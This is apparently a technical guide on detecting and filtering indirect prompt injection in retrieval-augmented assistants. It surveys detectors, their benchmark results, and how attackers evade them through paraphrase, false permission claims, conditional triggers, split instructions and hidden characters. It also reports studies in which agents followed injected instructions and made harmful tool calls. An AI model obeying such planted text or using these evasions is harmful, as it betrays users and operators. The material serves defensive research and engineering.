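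Each cleaning step works on the carriers it was designed for and has almost no effect on the rest. Neither step made much difference to ARIA labels, presumably because the sanitiser left them in place. Averaging the better cleaning result for each carrier gives about 10%, so the citation rule probably accounts for most of the further drop to 4.7%. Ghadamyari and Habibi found no benefit from asking for citations in their tests, so the rule's effect may not carry over to other systems.

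Sanitising added only 31 ms to a typical response time of about one second, and normalising added 5 ms. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. On 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum pages, using all three defences cut attack success from 22.7% to 4.3%. With adapted attacks, it fell from 28.9% to 5.4%.

Guo and Wei found that 31% of the attacks that still worked used invisible or look-alike characters inside code samples, where the formatting had preserved the characters. A company that exempts code from normalising to avoid damaging it will probably have the same weakness. Another 20% succeeded when the user's question resembled the injected task, and 49% were commands in the page's visible text.

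### Keyword and pattern rules

Once the text is normalised, the check that needs the least computation is a search for phrases that attackers often use, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. A program can search for thousands of phrases in a single pass. Khodayari and colleagues chose this method because machine-learning detectors would have cost too much to run on a billion pages. Rules can also match character patterns, such as long encoded strings, runs of invisible characters or role tags.

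In the web study, 54 templates covered 95% of the instructions, which suggests that many people copy the same wording and that a short list will catch those copies. But the researchers found their examples by searching for known phrases, so the figure is little help in estimating how many attacks a list would miss. For the same reason, they describe their count as a lower bound.

The study also roughly indicates how common false alarms are. It confirmed 49% of its matches, but it automatically counted every match in an HTTP header as real. Without the headers, only 7,500 of 23,319 matches (32%) were real instructions. A support article on how to recognise prompt injection would trigger the same rules, and so can an ordinary manual. Rai gives the example of a line about deleting all previous output, which is normal in a guide to a disk utility but malicious in a news story. A keyword match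 is therefore a better reason to check a document more closely than to delete it.

Rai's pattern filter caught only 68.8% of attacks, and cleaning the text first doesn't help it catch instructions that are already in plain sight. The sentence in the router company's ticket is in black type and ordinary letters, so every cleaning step leaves it unchanged. The company could add a rule that flags outside web addresses. That would catch this ticket, but it would also flag every ticket in which a customer has pasted a link to a courier's tracking page, and the attacker could avoid it by giving a phone number instead.

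## Building or choosing a detector of injected instructions

A detector has to respond to meaning, not just set phrases, to catch the malicious sentence in the router company's ticket. Researchers have built such detectors in four main ways: training a small classifier on labelled texts, asking a language model whether a text contains injected instructions, examining a model's internal activity while it processes the text, and checking whether the model can still do a simple task afterwards.

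All four are designed to detect instructions, unlike content-safety models, which are also called guardrails. A company that installs a content-safety model to stop prompt injection won't get the protection it expects.

### Harmful requests and misplaced instructions

A content-safety model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, checks a conversation for harmful material. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's two tasks as judging whether a user's request is unsafe and whether the reply is unsafe. An injection detector instead has to decide whether text that should contain only data contains instructions for the generator.

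An injection detector and a content-safety model can disagree in either direction. A customer who asks the router assistant how to build a bomb is making a harmful request, but an injection detector should pass it because it is the customer's own request and arrives through the channel meant for requests. A content-safety model is unlikely to flag the ticket that sends refund queries to an outside address, because the ticket contains nothing violent or obscene.

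Tests confirm that content-safety models are bad at detecting injected instructions. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama Guard 3 caught about 6% of the injected documents on average, and at most 39.11% in any condition. Rai tested a smaller version, which did slightly worse than flagging passages at random: it caught 43.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 45.9% of harmless passages.

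The company may still want a content-safety model to check its customers' questions, but it should not give that model the retrieved documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. When the models judged answers instead of requests, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts.

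Adding a single passage changed many of the guards' verdicts, even when the passage was chosen at random. Harmless text seems to push a guard towards answering "safe". On requests that sound dangerous but aren't, most of the changes corrected a false alarm. Telling the guards to ignore the passages or letting one of them reason for longer helped only a little. She et al. tested content-safety models, so their percentages don't carry over to injection detectors. Their results are still a good reason not to rely on one general guard, run over the whole prompt, to both judge content safety and detect injections.

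### A small classifier trained on examples

Most released injection detectors are small classifiers, and many build on DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that reads text but doesn't write it. The software splits a chunk into tokens, and the model produces a vector for each token that reflects the words around it. The classifier takes the vector at the first position, h, which training turns into a summary of the whole text, and multiplies it by a matrix of trained weights W:

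z = Wᵀh

The result is a pair of numbers called logits, one for "clean" and one for "injected". A standard formula converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

p(injected) = exp(z_injected) / (exp(z_clean) + exp(z_injected))

Suppose the refund ticket gets a logit of −0.8 for "clean" and 1.4 for "injected" (the numbers are invented). The score is then 4.06 / (0.45 + 4.06), or about 0.90. Picking the label with the larger logit is the same as flagging every text that scores above 0.5.

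The weights come from training on texts with known labels. For each text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the ticket really contains an injected instruction, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If a person had labelled it harmless, the loss would be −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. The program adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all N training texts:

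L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its correct label. This is the cross-entropy objective that Chen and colleagues used.

Chen and colleagues built a training set in which 60% of the documents contained an injected instruction. A classifier's scores partly reflect the proportion of attacks in its training data, and attacks are far rarer in real tickets, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that nine in ten tickets with that score are malicious.

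Collecting real attacks is slow, so developers usually make their own. Chen and colleagues inserted tasks from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models, into about 19,000 ordinary documents. Rai had one large model write 5,233 labeled pairs of questions and passages, then had a larger model from a different family label them without seeing the original labels. The labels matched for 95.0% of the pairs, and Rai trained the detector on part of that matching set in less than 15 minutes on one machine. However, the same attack templates appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than real use. The router company could build a similar dataset from its own help pages and old tickets, but it would need to write some test attacks separately.

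Many of these classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time. A chunk of 512 English words is usually longer than 512 tokens, so the filter has to check it in overlapping parts and use the highest score.

### A language model as judge

A developer who has no training data can ask a general language model for a verdict. The prompt explains what counts as an injected instruction, includes the chunk and asks for a yes or a no. The filter can simply read the answer, but it gets a more useful result from the probabilities that the model assigns to its first token. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, computed the score as

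score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

adding together variants of each word, such as different capitalisations. If the model gives 0.62 to "yes" and 0.18 to "no", the score is 0.62 / 0.80, or 0.775. Some hosted models don't provide these probabilities, and the developer then gets only the verdict.

The choice of model makes a large difference. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested judges on direct injections written for six applications, such as a travel assistant. GPT-4o missed 7% to 16% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3% to 13% of the harmless prompts. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, missed 58% to 76% and wrongly flagged 20% to 63%. GPT-4o helped write the test prompts, which may have given it an advantage.

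The wording of the prompt probably matters too. Liu gave judges the user's request and a text, and asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, one judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the model's limits.

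An attacker who suspects that a judge is in use can also address an instruction to it in the text it checks, and the judge has the same difficulty as the generator in telling instructions from data.

Some trained detectors write out their verdict. Rai's detector, a small language model, writes about 36 words of reasoning before its label. Producing those words causes most of the delay when it checks a single chunk, so Rai suggests dropping them.

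### Reading a model's internal activations

PIShield, released in October 2025 by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Duke University, computes its score from a language model's internal vectors rather than from text the model generates. As a model processes text, each of its layers updates a vector for every token, and the vector for the last token draws on everything before it. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PIShield* that in some layers of an ordinary chat model, the last-token vectors fall into two groups, depending on whether the text contains an instruction.

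To check a chunk, PIShield runs it through Llama 3.1 8B once and takes the last token's vector, r, from layer 14. It then applies logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is:

p(injected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · r + b)))

where w is a list of trained weights and b is a single trained number. PIShield flags the chunk if the result is above 0.5. The language model itself needs no training. The researchers fitted w and b on 10,000 clean and 10,000 injected texts, tried every layer and kept the one that classified a held-out fifth of the texts most accurately.

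On average across its benchmarks, PIShield missed 1.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts. It also caught at least 98% of attacks optimised against it with full knowledge of the detector, though the optimisation ran for only 100 steps. No layer worked well for detection in the version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the useful signal comes from that training.

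The low false positive rate may not hold for the router company. PIShield detects whether a text contains an instruction, and the clean half of its training data contained none. The clean test texts were mostly encyclopedia passages, stories and short pieces of data such as lists of answer options. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions in a document can cause false alarms, and help pages consist mostly of instructions. The company could add its help pages to the clean training texts and refit the classifier with little effort. It is unclear whether the vectors separate instructions to a customer from instructions to the assistant as well as they separate instructions from encyclopedia prose.

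PIShield uses a model's internal activations, which hosted services don't normally expose, so it needs a model with open weights. This model can be different from the generator, so a company whose assistant runs on a closed model can use a small open one for detection.

### A test task with a known answer

DataSentinel uses a model's weakness for injected instructions as the means of detecting them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, built on an earlier technique called known-answer detection. For each text, the filter generates a random key of seven characters. It tells a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the text. If the text is clean, the model should output the key. If the text contains an injected instruction, the model may follow that instead and forget the key. The rule is

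flag x if k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where x is the text, k the key, s the instruction to repeat it, g the detection model and ‖ the joining of two texts. Because the key is random, an attacker can't arrange for it to appear by writing it into the document.

With an ordinary model the method misses attacks that the model manages to resist. A more gullible model would be a better detector, so the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to be easier to redirect. The training is a contest between a simulated attacker and the detection model. The attacker looks for text that makes the application's generator carry out an injected task while the detection model still outputs the key. Then the training program updates the detection model to solve

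min over g: −(average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x_attack))) + β × (average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x_clean)))

Here ℓ is a loss that is small when the model outputs the key. The first term rewards the model for failing to output the key when the text contains an attack, the second rewards it for outputting the key when the text is clean, and β balances the two. The attacker then tries again against the updated model.

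Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 injected texts, covering nine kinds of attack and seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarising. It wrongly flagged almost no clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks in any setting. Known-answer detection with an unmodified model wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of the attacks generated by optimisation.

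Those tests used short texts, such as single sentences and text messages. When Zou and colleagues ran DataSentinel on two collections of long documents of up to 10,000 words, it flagged every clean document. They were promoting a competing detector, but an unfavourable setup probably doesn't fully explain a 100% false positive rate. A 512-word chunk falls between the two tests in length, so the router company would have to measure the false positive rate on its own chunks.

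DataSentinel is also weaker when the attacker wants the generator to do its normal task but get it wrong, because the attacker can sometimes achieve this by changing only the data. For example, a ticket could state that the refunds page has moved to a new address. That statement contains no instruction, so nothing in it would lead the detection model to omit its key.

### What training achieved in early 2025

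Chen and colleagues' February 2025 experiment is a useful baseline because it gave the same test to ready-made detectors, general language models and specially trained detectors. They took 900 questions from SQuAD, whose documents are tidy Wikipedia paragraphs, and 900 from TriviaQA, whose documents include web pages with leftover menus and formatting marks. They inserted an instruction for phishing, advertising or propaganda at the beginning, middle or end of each document. They presented these instructions in five styles. One was the bare instruction, and the others added material such as a call to disregard earlier instructions or a fake reply suggesting that the task was finished.

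The specially trained detectors learned only from SQuAD documents and bare instructions. The recall figures below are averages over the 15 combinations of position and style.

| Detector | Recall, SQuAD | Recall, TriviaQA | False positives, SQuAD | False positives, TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 23% | 15% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 93% | 78% | 0% | 0.2% |
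| Llama 3 8B as judge | 79% | 94% | 2.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2 7B as judge | 43% | 53% | 0.7% | 34.3% |
| Trained DeBERTa | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Trained Qwen2 0.5B | 97% | 97% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Trained Qwen2 1.5B | 98% | 97% | 0% | 11.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing detectors struggle with indirect injection. That is true of most of them but slightly understates the performance of Prompt Guard, which did well on SQuAD. Protect AI's classifier, which was trained on direct attacks, caught almost nothing unless the text said to ignore earlier instructions. Llama 3 detected injections well on TriviaQA, but it also flagged three quarters of the clean documents.

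Training raised recall to between 97% and 99.9%, even for styles that the detectors had never seen, but it also caused false alarms on unfamiliar documents. At DeBERTa's false alarm rate of 12.4%, the router company's filter would flag about 124,000 harmless chunks in an index of a million. Using a smaller share of injected documents in training reduced false alarms but reduced recall by more.

The false alarm rate also depended on which documents the detector was trained on. On new documents from the same collection, no detector wrongly flagged more than 0.22%. DeBERTa trained on the messy TriviaQA documents wrongly flagged only 0.44% of the tidy SQuAD ones, but when trained on SQuAD it wrongly flagged 12.4% of the TriviaQA ones. The smallest Qwen2 model had high error rates in both directions (27.3% and 18.9%), so training on messy documents does not always prevent false alarms. The company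 should still include both polished help pages and tickets, with their typing errors and pasted error messages, in its training set.

Detectors trained on instructions in only one part of a document were much worse at finding them elsewhere, especially if that part was the start or end rather than the middle. The main experiment therefore used all three positions, with the instruction in the middle of half the injected documents. Developers were still working on such training data in November 2026, when *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) presented a dataset that its title calls "position-neutral".

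The test was easier than the router company's problem in that the inserted instructions were unrelated to the surrounding documents. An advertisement that interrupts a paragraph about colonial America, for example, stands out much more than a line about refunds in a ticket about refunds. The same paper also tested ways of removing the instruction from a flagged document.

### Detectors released since then

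Published scores for the same detector can vary widely. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Prompt Guard flagged almost no clean documents. Rai found that it caught 90.0% of attacks but wrongly flagged 69.0% of harmless passages, and Kholkar and Ahuja measured false positive rates from 24% to 100% on harmless prompts that contained suspicious-sounding phrases. Some of the difference may come from settings, since Prompt Guard labels injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) separately, and testers can count these labels differently. Most of it probably comes from the choice of harmless texts. Wikipedia paragraphs rarely contain instructions, whereas Rai's passages included documentation and how-to guides, which are much closer to the router company's help pages.

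In October 2026, Liu, who was not part of the DataSentinel team, ran the broadest independent comparison of 15 released detectors. Two of the three test sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate AI agents that call tools such as calendars and shop databases. Liu first replayed the tool calls without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls. The third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. Liu also measured false alarms on ordinary text from software guides, business emails and educational web pages.

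| Detector | Year | False positives, ordinary text | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 2025 | 9.4% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2025 | 0.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 2026 | 57.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 12.0% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
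| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The false positive column uses each detector's default threshold. For the recall columns, Liu set the threshold separately on each test set so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that set.

No detector does well on every test, and a detector's rank on one test poorly predicts its rank on another. PIGuard comes first on BIPIA and close to last on AgentDojo. Liu traced this to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were in that data, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document.

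Training on the wording of an attack did little to help PIGuard detect it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, whereas the test placed them inside product records. The detector caught 52.1% of outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of outputs containing other attacks. Liu searched the main sources of Horizon-Labs's training data and found none of the attacks word for word, but that detector had been trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that look like its training inputs.

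False alarms also depend on format. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool's message confirming a password change. It also wrongly flagged 24.6% of passages from software guides, but the rate fell to 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. This supports cleaning text before passing it to the detector, at least with PIGuard.

For a company choosing a detector for RAG, the BIPIA column may be the most relevant, because emails resemble support tickets more than database records do. Horizon-Labs led both agent tests but caught only 37.7% of attacks on BIPIA. The attacks that most detectors missed asked for a harmless, unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and the others at most 20%. Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2 still look like the best starting points because they rarely flag ordinary text. The company has to measure their recall on tickets by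 planting test instructions in its own.

Developers tend to report higher figures for their own detectors, for the reason Liu gives. Munirathinam's *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a reported accuracy of 98.49% and a false positive rate of 0.5% for PromptSentinel-X, a classifier released in 2026, but notes that the classifier's training and test texts came from the same collection. CaptureGuard, which Kholkar and Ahuja trained for particular applications, caught at least 99.85% of attacks in their own tests but 54.8% of those in BIPIA.

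Munirathinam's toolkit, prompt-shield, includes a detector that looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document. In his own tests, it scored perfectly on a synthetic benchmark released with the toolkit but caught none of the 30 attacks in a fresh set of 50 business documents. The toolkit's pattern rules, which need no machine learning, caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect ones. A trained detector is worth using only if it catches more of the subtle attacks than these rules do.

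Rai also tried a detector of injected instructions on knowledge poisoning. It labelled 298 of 300 passages containing false statements safe.

### Matching a detector to the work

Zou and colleagues timed several detectors on the same benchmarks. At those speeds, scanning the router company's million chunks one at a time would take about 3.4 hours with Protect AI's small classifier, 9.3 hours with PIShield, nearly nine days with DataSentinel and 12 days with a GPT-4o mini judge.

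The company could save most of that time by running a small classifier on every chunk and sending only the doubtful ones to a judge. If 5% were doubtful, the judge would need about 14 and a half hours. This would miss attacks that the classifier confidently passes, so the company should also send the judge a random sample of low-scoring chunks.

| Kind of detector | Data needed | Delay per text | Model access | Typical failure |
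|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | Thousands of labelled texts, or none if a released model suits the documents | 12–14 ms | The classifier's own weights | False alarms and missed attacks on unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Language model as judge | None for training, but labelled texts to test the prompt | About 1 s | Any capable model, with token probabilities if the filter needs a score | Misses whole kinds of attack; small models do badly |
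| Activation reader (PIShield) | 20,000 labelled texts in the published version | 33 ms | Internal activations of an open model trained to follow instructions | May flag legitimate instructions, such as those on help pages |
| Known-answer test (DataSentinel) | A set of example tasks, from which training generates the attacks | 750 ms | Weights of a model that the developer can fine-tune | Flags long clean documents; weaker when the attack resembles the application's own task |

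## Why the same harmful instruction is hard to recognise in different words

The ticket in the router company's collection contains a sentence telling the assistant to send refund customers to an outside web address. If the head of support had put the same sentence on the refunds page because a contractor now handles refunds, the assistant should follow it. Whether a sentence is an injected instruction depends on its meaning, its author and the job the assistant is doing. A detector learns mostly from wording, which is only loosely connected to these three things.

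How an instruction should be treated can depend on the user's request as much as on who wrote it. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe a document with a line telling the reader to send the completed report to an address. The line is just part of the content if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user wants the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A detector that receives only the document gives it the same score in both cases, so the detector is bound to be wrong in one of them.

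### What detectors learn from examples

Training adjusts a classifier until it separates the labelled examples, but the classifier may rely on different features from those a person would use. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on direct attacks and learned to recognise a kind of text rather than injections, so it flagged essentially every document from an unfamiliar field, including the harmless ones.

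Detectors can also learn to rely on particular words. Kholkar and Ahuja used GPT-4o to reword the linking phrases in attacks to avoid common trigger words, and put trigger words into harmless prompts. In five of six applications, a detector called InjecGuard then missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts. The test covered only direct injection and was designed to expose this weakness, so these rates are a poor guide to how InjecGuard performs on ordinary traffic.

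More training examples help, but no collection can include every wording. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, count the possible texts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000:

(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Almost all of these are gibberish, so the figure greatly exaggerates the number of usable attacks. A program in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful idea of the scale. It combines 32 sentence patterns, 10 linking words, 24 conditions and 104 requests into 798,720 different instructions, all of one kind and in one language.

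Damianakis and Psounis argue that this variety has a simpler underlying structure. In their scheme, an attacker can change the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason given for obeying, the situation or role it describes, or the form of the answer it demands. A detector that recognised these patterns could also catch instructions in unfamiliar wording.

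Damianakis and Psounis tested whether an embedding model can recognise how an attack is built. Such models normally group texts by topic, so they instructed this one to represent each attack's construction instead. The resulting groups agreed with the attacks' labels about halfway between chance and a perfect match. This is encouraging, but the experiment compared attacks only with other attacks, so it doesn't show whether the same vectors would separate an attack from an ordinary help page.

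### Ways of varying a request

The simplest variation is a paraphrase, which makes the same request in different words. A paraphrase is less useful to an attacker if the generator is also less likely to obey it, and *GitInject* (2026) reports a small test of this. A model wrote ten paraphrases of each of two injected instructions for an AI agent that handles proposed code changes. All 20 worked when placed in a configuration file, and all 20 failed when placed in the description of a proposed change. The original instructions had the same results, so in this test success depended on where the text was rather than how it was worded.

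That test used one agent and ran each paraphrase once per position. Results from public competitions suggest that finding an effective wording is often harder. Damianakis and Psounis report that in two competitions, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. Still, an attacker with one effective instruction may be able to produce many others with little effort. Developers can train a detector on paraphrases, but *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that an attacker can then adapt to the new version.

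People often phrase instructions as questions or polite remarks instead of commands, such as by asking whether someone could do something or mentioning that a reply would be welcome. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested how an email assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B responds to this kind of language. The user had asked only for a summary of some emails. The emails contained ordinary requests to the user, and some mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. The assistant sent a reply in 49.8% of cases.

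A statement can have the same effect as an instruction without requesting anything. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made a second version of each email, changing one clause to claim that the assistant already had permission to reply. The assistant replied to 54.0% of these. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard then scored all 4,200 pairs. When one email with the false claim and one without it were chosen at random, the detectors gave the email with the claim a higher score 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither version of the emails contained the usual vocabulary of an attack, so the detectors had few cues to tell them apart.

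A writer can also change the subject gradually. Kholkar and Ahuja's attacks begin with a normal question for the application and move to the harmful request through a mild transition. A detector that looks for sudden breaks in topic or style then has less to detect, and a filter that tries to cut out the harmful part may also remove useful text. In other attacks the subject never changes. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an invoice contains an instruction to report a lower total than the one shown. Similarly, the router company's ticket answers a question about refunds with an instruction about refunds.

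The ticket's instruction also applies only when someone asks about refunds. Chang and colleagues warn that such conditions can defeat detectors that use a test task. DataSentinel, for example, instructs a model to repeat a random key and checks whether it still does so when given the text. The test includes no question about refunds, so the model may ignore the ticket's instruction and repeat the key, in which case the ticket would pass as clean.

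Attackers can use other languages and encodings that the generator handles better than the detector. A large generator may be able to process a language that was rare in a small detector's training data. Rai, for instance, trained and tested a detector only on English. If the router company has customers who write in Spanish or Turkish, it needs test attacks in those languages too, or a translation step before the detector. The filter can hold back encoded text that it can't decode, because such text looks unusual, but it can't hold back every ticket written in Turkish.

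An attacker can also split an instruction across documents. Chang and colleagues describe a documented attack on Devin, a coding agent, in which two web pages each supplied part of the instructions. Overlapping chunks don't help because the parts were never in the same document. A filter can check all the chunks retrieved for one question together, but in a long conversation the assistant could receive the first part several questions before the second.

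Public tests cover these variations unevenly. Chang and colleagues found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined consist mainly of visible, unconditional instructions, written in one piece and in language that a person can read directly. Across all nine, 13% of the possible pairs of attack features never occurred. Real attackers do combine features. Of six publicly documented attacks that the researchers classified, two were conditional, one was in several pieces, one was hidden and one needed decoding. A high benchmark score may therefore be weak evidence that a system will recognise a reworded version of the same attack.

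Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. According to *Confidently Wrong*, many "attacks" in BIPIA are harmless instructions, such as recommending a book or translating the answer. A detector that gives these a low score is arguably right if it is meant to find dangerous text, but wrong if it is meant to find any instruction that the user didn't give. The router company should decide which kind of detector it wants before it labels its own test set.

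### The same sentence in a manual and in a news story

Rai designed nokast-secureRAG, the detector described earlier, to use context, such as whether an order to delete all previous output appears in a software guide or a news story. The detector reads the user's question and a retrieved passage together, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. It is based on Qwen2.5, a language model with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware.

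Of Rai's 5,233 machine-written pairs of questions and passages, 3,116 were safe, 1,917 were malicious and 200 were borderline. The malicious passages contained instructions to override the assistant's task, redefine its role or permissions, or reveal personal data, among other things. The main test used 659 pairs whose labels a second model had confirmed.

To test context separately, Rai created 120 matched pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair contain an identical sentence, which is legitimate in one and an attack in the other. A detector succeeds on a pair only if it labels both passages correctly. Random guessing between "safe" and "malicious" would succeed 25% of the time.

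| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Both passages in a pair correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt Guard has high recall but does worst on the matched pairs because it also flags most of the legitimate passages. Training clearly helped the small model, which caught only 11.6% of attacks beforehand.

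The matched pairs, which Rai presents as the most direct evidence that a detector should read the question, are weaker evidence than that description suggests. The keyword rules and the three released detectors received the whole passage but not the question, and the passage itself shows whether it is a manual or a news story. Protect AI's classifier got 54.2% of the pairs right from the passages alone. Nokast-secureRAG's lead of about 21 percentage points could come from reading the question or from training on similar material. The labels are also less certain than in the main test, because the second model disagreed with the labels on roughly half of the pairs.

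Rai's masking tests help separate the two explanations, although they used the main test set rather than the matched pairs. The detector caught no attacks when the passage was hidden, but hiding the question barely changed its results. When Rai paired each passage with a question from a different record, recall stayed at 99.0%, but the false positive rate rose to 8.5%, an increase from nine to about 29 of the 342 harmless passages.

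These results suggest that the detector relies mostly on the passage, and that the question mainly helps it avoid flagging harmless text. The detector did worse with a wrong question than with none, so if the router company scores a chunk when one customer asks about refunds, it shouldn't reuse that score when another asks about passwords. It could store a score computed without any question and rerun the detector with the real question only when that score is doubtful.

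The high recall probably won't carry over to real tickets, because the training and test data share attack templates. Borderline text also remains a weakness. The detector labelled only one of the six borderline examples correctly, though that is a small sample.

Training also made the detector less likely to flag false passages that contain no instructions. Rai tested it on 300 such passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark for knowledge poisoning. One gives the wrong number of episodes for a season of a television show. The untrained model flagged 14.3% of the passages, while the trained detector, nokast-secureRAG, flagged only 0.7% because it had learned to treat text without instructions as safe.

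### When the deciding fact is outside the text

Even a detector that reads the question and the whole document may lack the fact it needs to identify an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if that statement is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false.

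Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse harmful instructions using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be proper in one setting and improper in another. To apply it, an assistant must know who made the request, who will receive the result, whose interests it affects, what it involves and what authority permits it. An attacker can lie about any of these. They argue informally that no fixed rule can solve the problem, because it would either block true claims of approval along with false ones or accept both.

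The argument is convincing when the assistant has no way to check a claim. In a RAG system, however, the company often has information that is not in the text. The ticketing system records that a customer wrote the ticket, and customers have no authority to change where refunds go. A rule based on that record would block the malicious sentence however politely the attacker phrased it.

Records of authorship help less when the text comes from a trusted person or account. An employee might copy a customer's text into a help page, or an attacker might take over an employee's account. Chang and colleagues separate attacks by whether the system trusts their source, partly because defences that restrict only untrusted text miss attacks from trusted sources. The company could use authorship as strong evidence and still scan what its employees write.

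### Instructions that wait for a condition

Szczepaniak and colleagues studied instructions that stay inactive until the user says or does something later in the conversation. They wrote each malicious request in two forms, one to obey immediately and one to obey when a condition was met, and placed both in the same document. They tested 896 pairs on each of seven models, which acted as agents with tools for tasks such as banking and email. They counted an attack as successful only if the model made the harmful tool call.

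On average, 2.4% of the immediate instructions and 16.5% of the conditional ones succeeded. The difference was largest in models that almost always refused the immediate form. Grok-4.20 followed none of the immediate instructions and 34.2% of the conditional ones, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.1% to 26.1%. Two Qwen models followed at most 2.1% of either form. A second chance to follow the instruction doesn't explain the difference, because both versions of the conversation had the same later message and no immediate instruction succeeded at that point.

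The researchers then tested three released detectors on 1,870 documents containing conditional instructions and 3,998 harmless ones. They describe the detectors as "miscalibrated" on the attacks rather than unable to detect them. For example, Prompt Guard 2 scored a conditional attack higher than a harmless document about 95% of the time, but it flagged only 16.5% of the attacks because most scored below its default threshold of 0.5. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it flagged 52.7%.

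Next, the researchers retrained the detectors on conditional instructions. They also built their own detector, DeFuse, which divides a document into overlapping 15-word windows, scores each one, and uses the highest score. The table compares the detectors before and after retraining, with recall measured at a 1% false positive rate. The attack success rates come from a separate test on a live agent, where 34.3% of conditional attacks succeeded without a detector.

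| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse | – | 99.6% | – | 25.8% |

Retraining Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard cut attack success to about 8%, so the missing examples explain much of their earlier failure. PIShield got better on documents but worse on the agent's data. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to their mistake of retraining it on texts cut to 256 tokens and then running it on much longer ones. They consider its earlier result more reliable.

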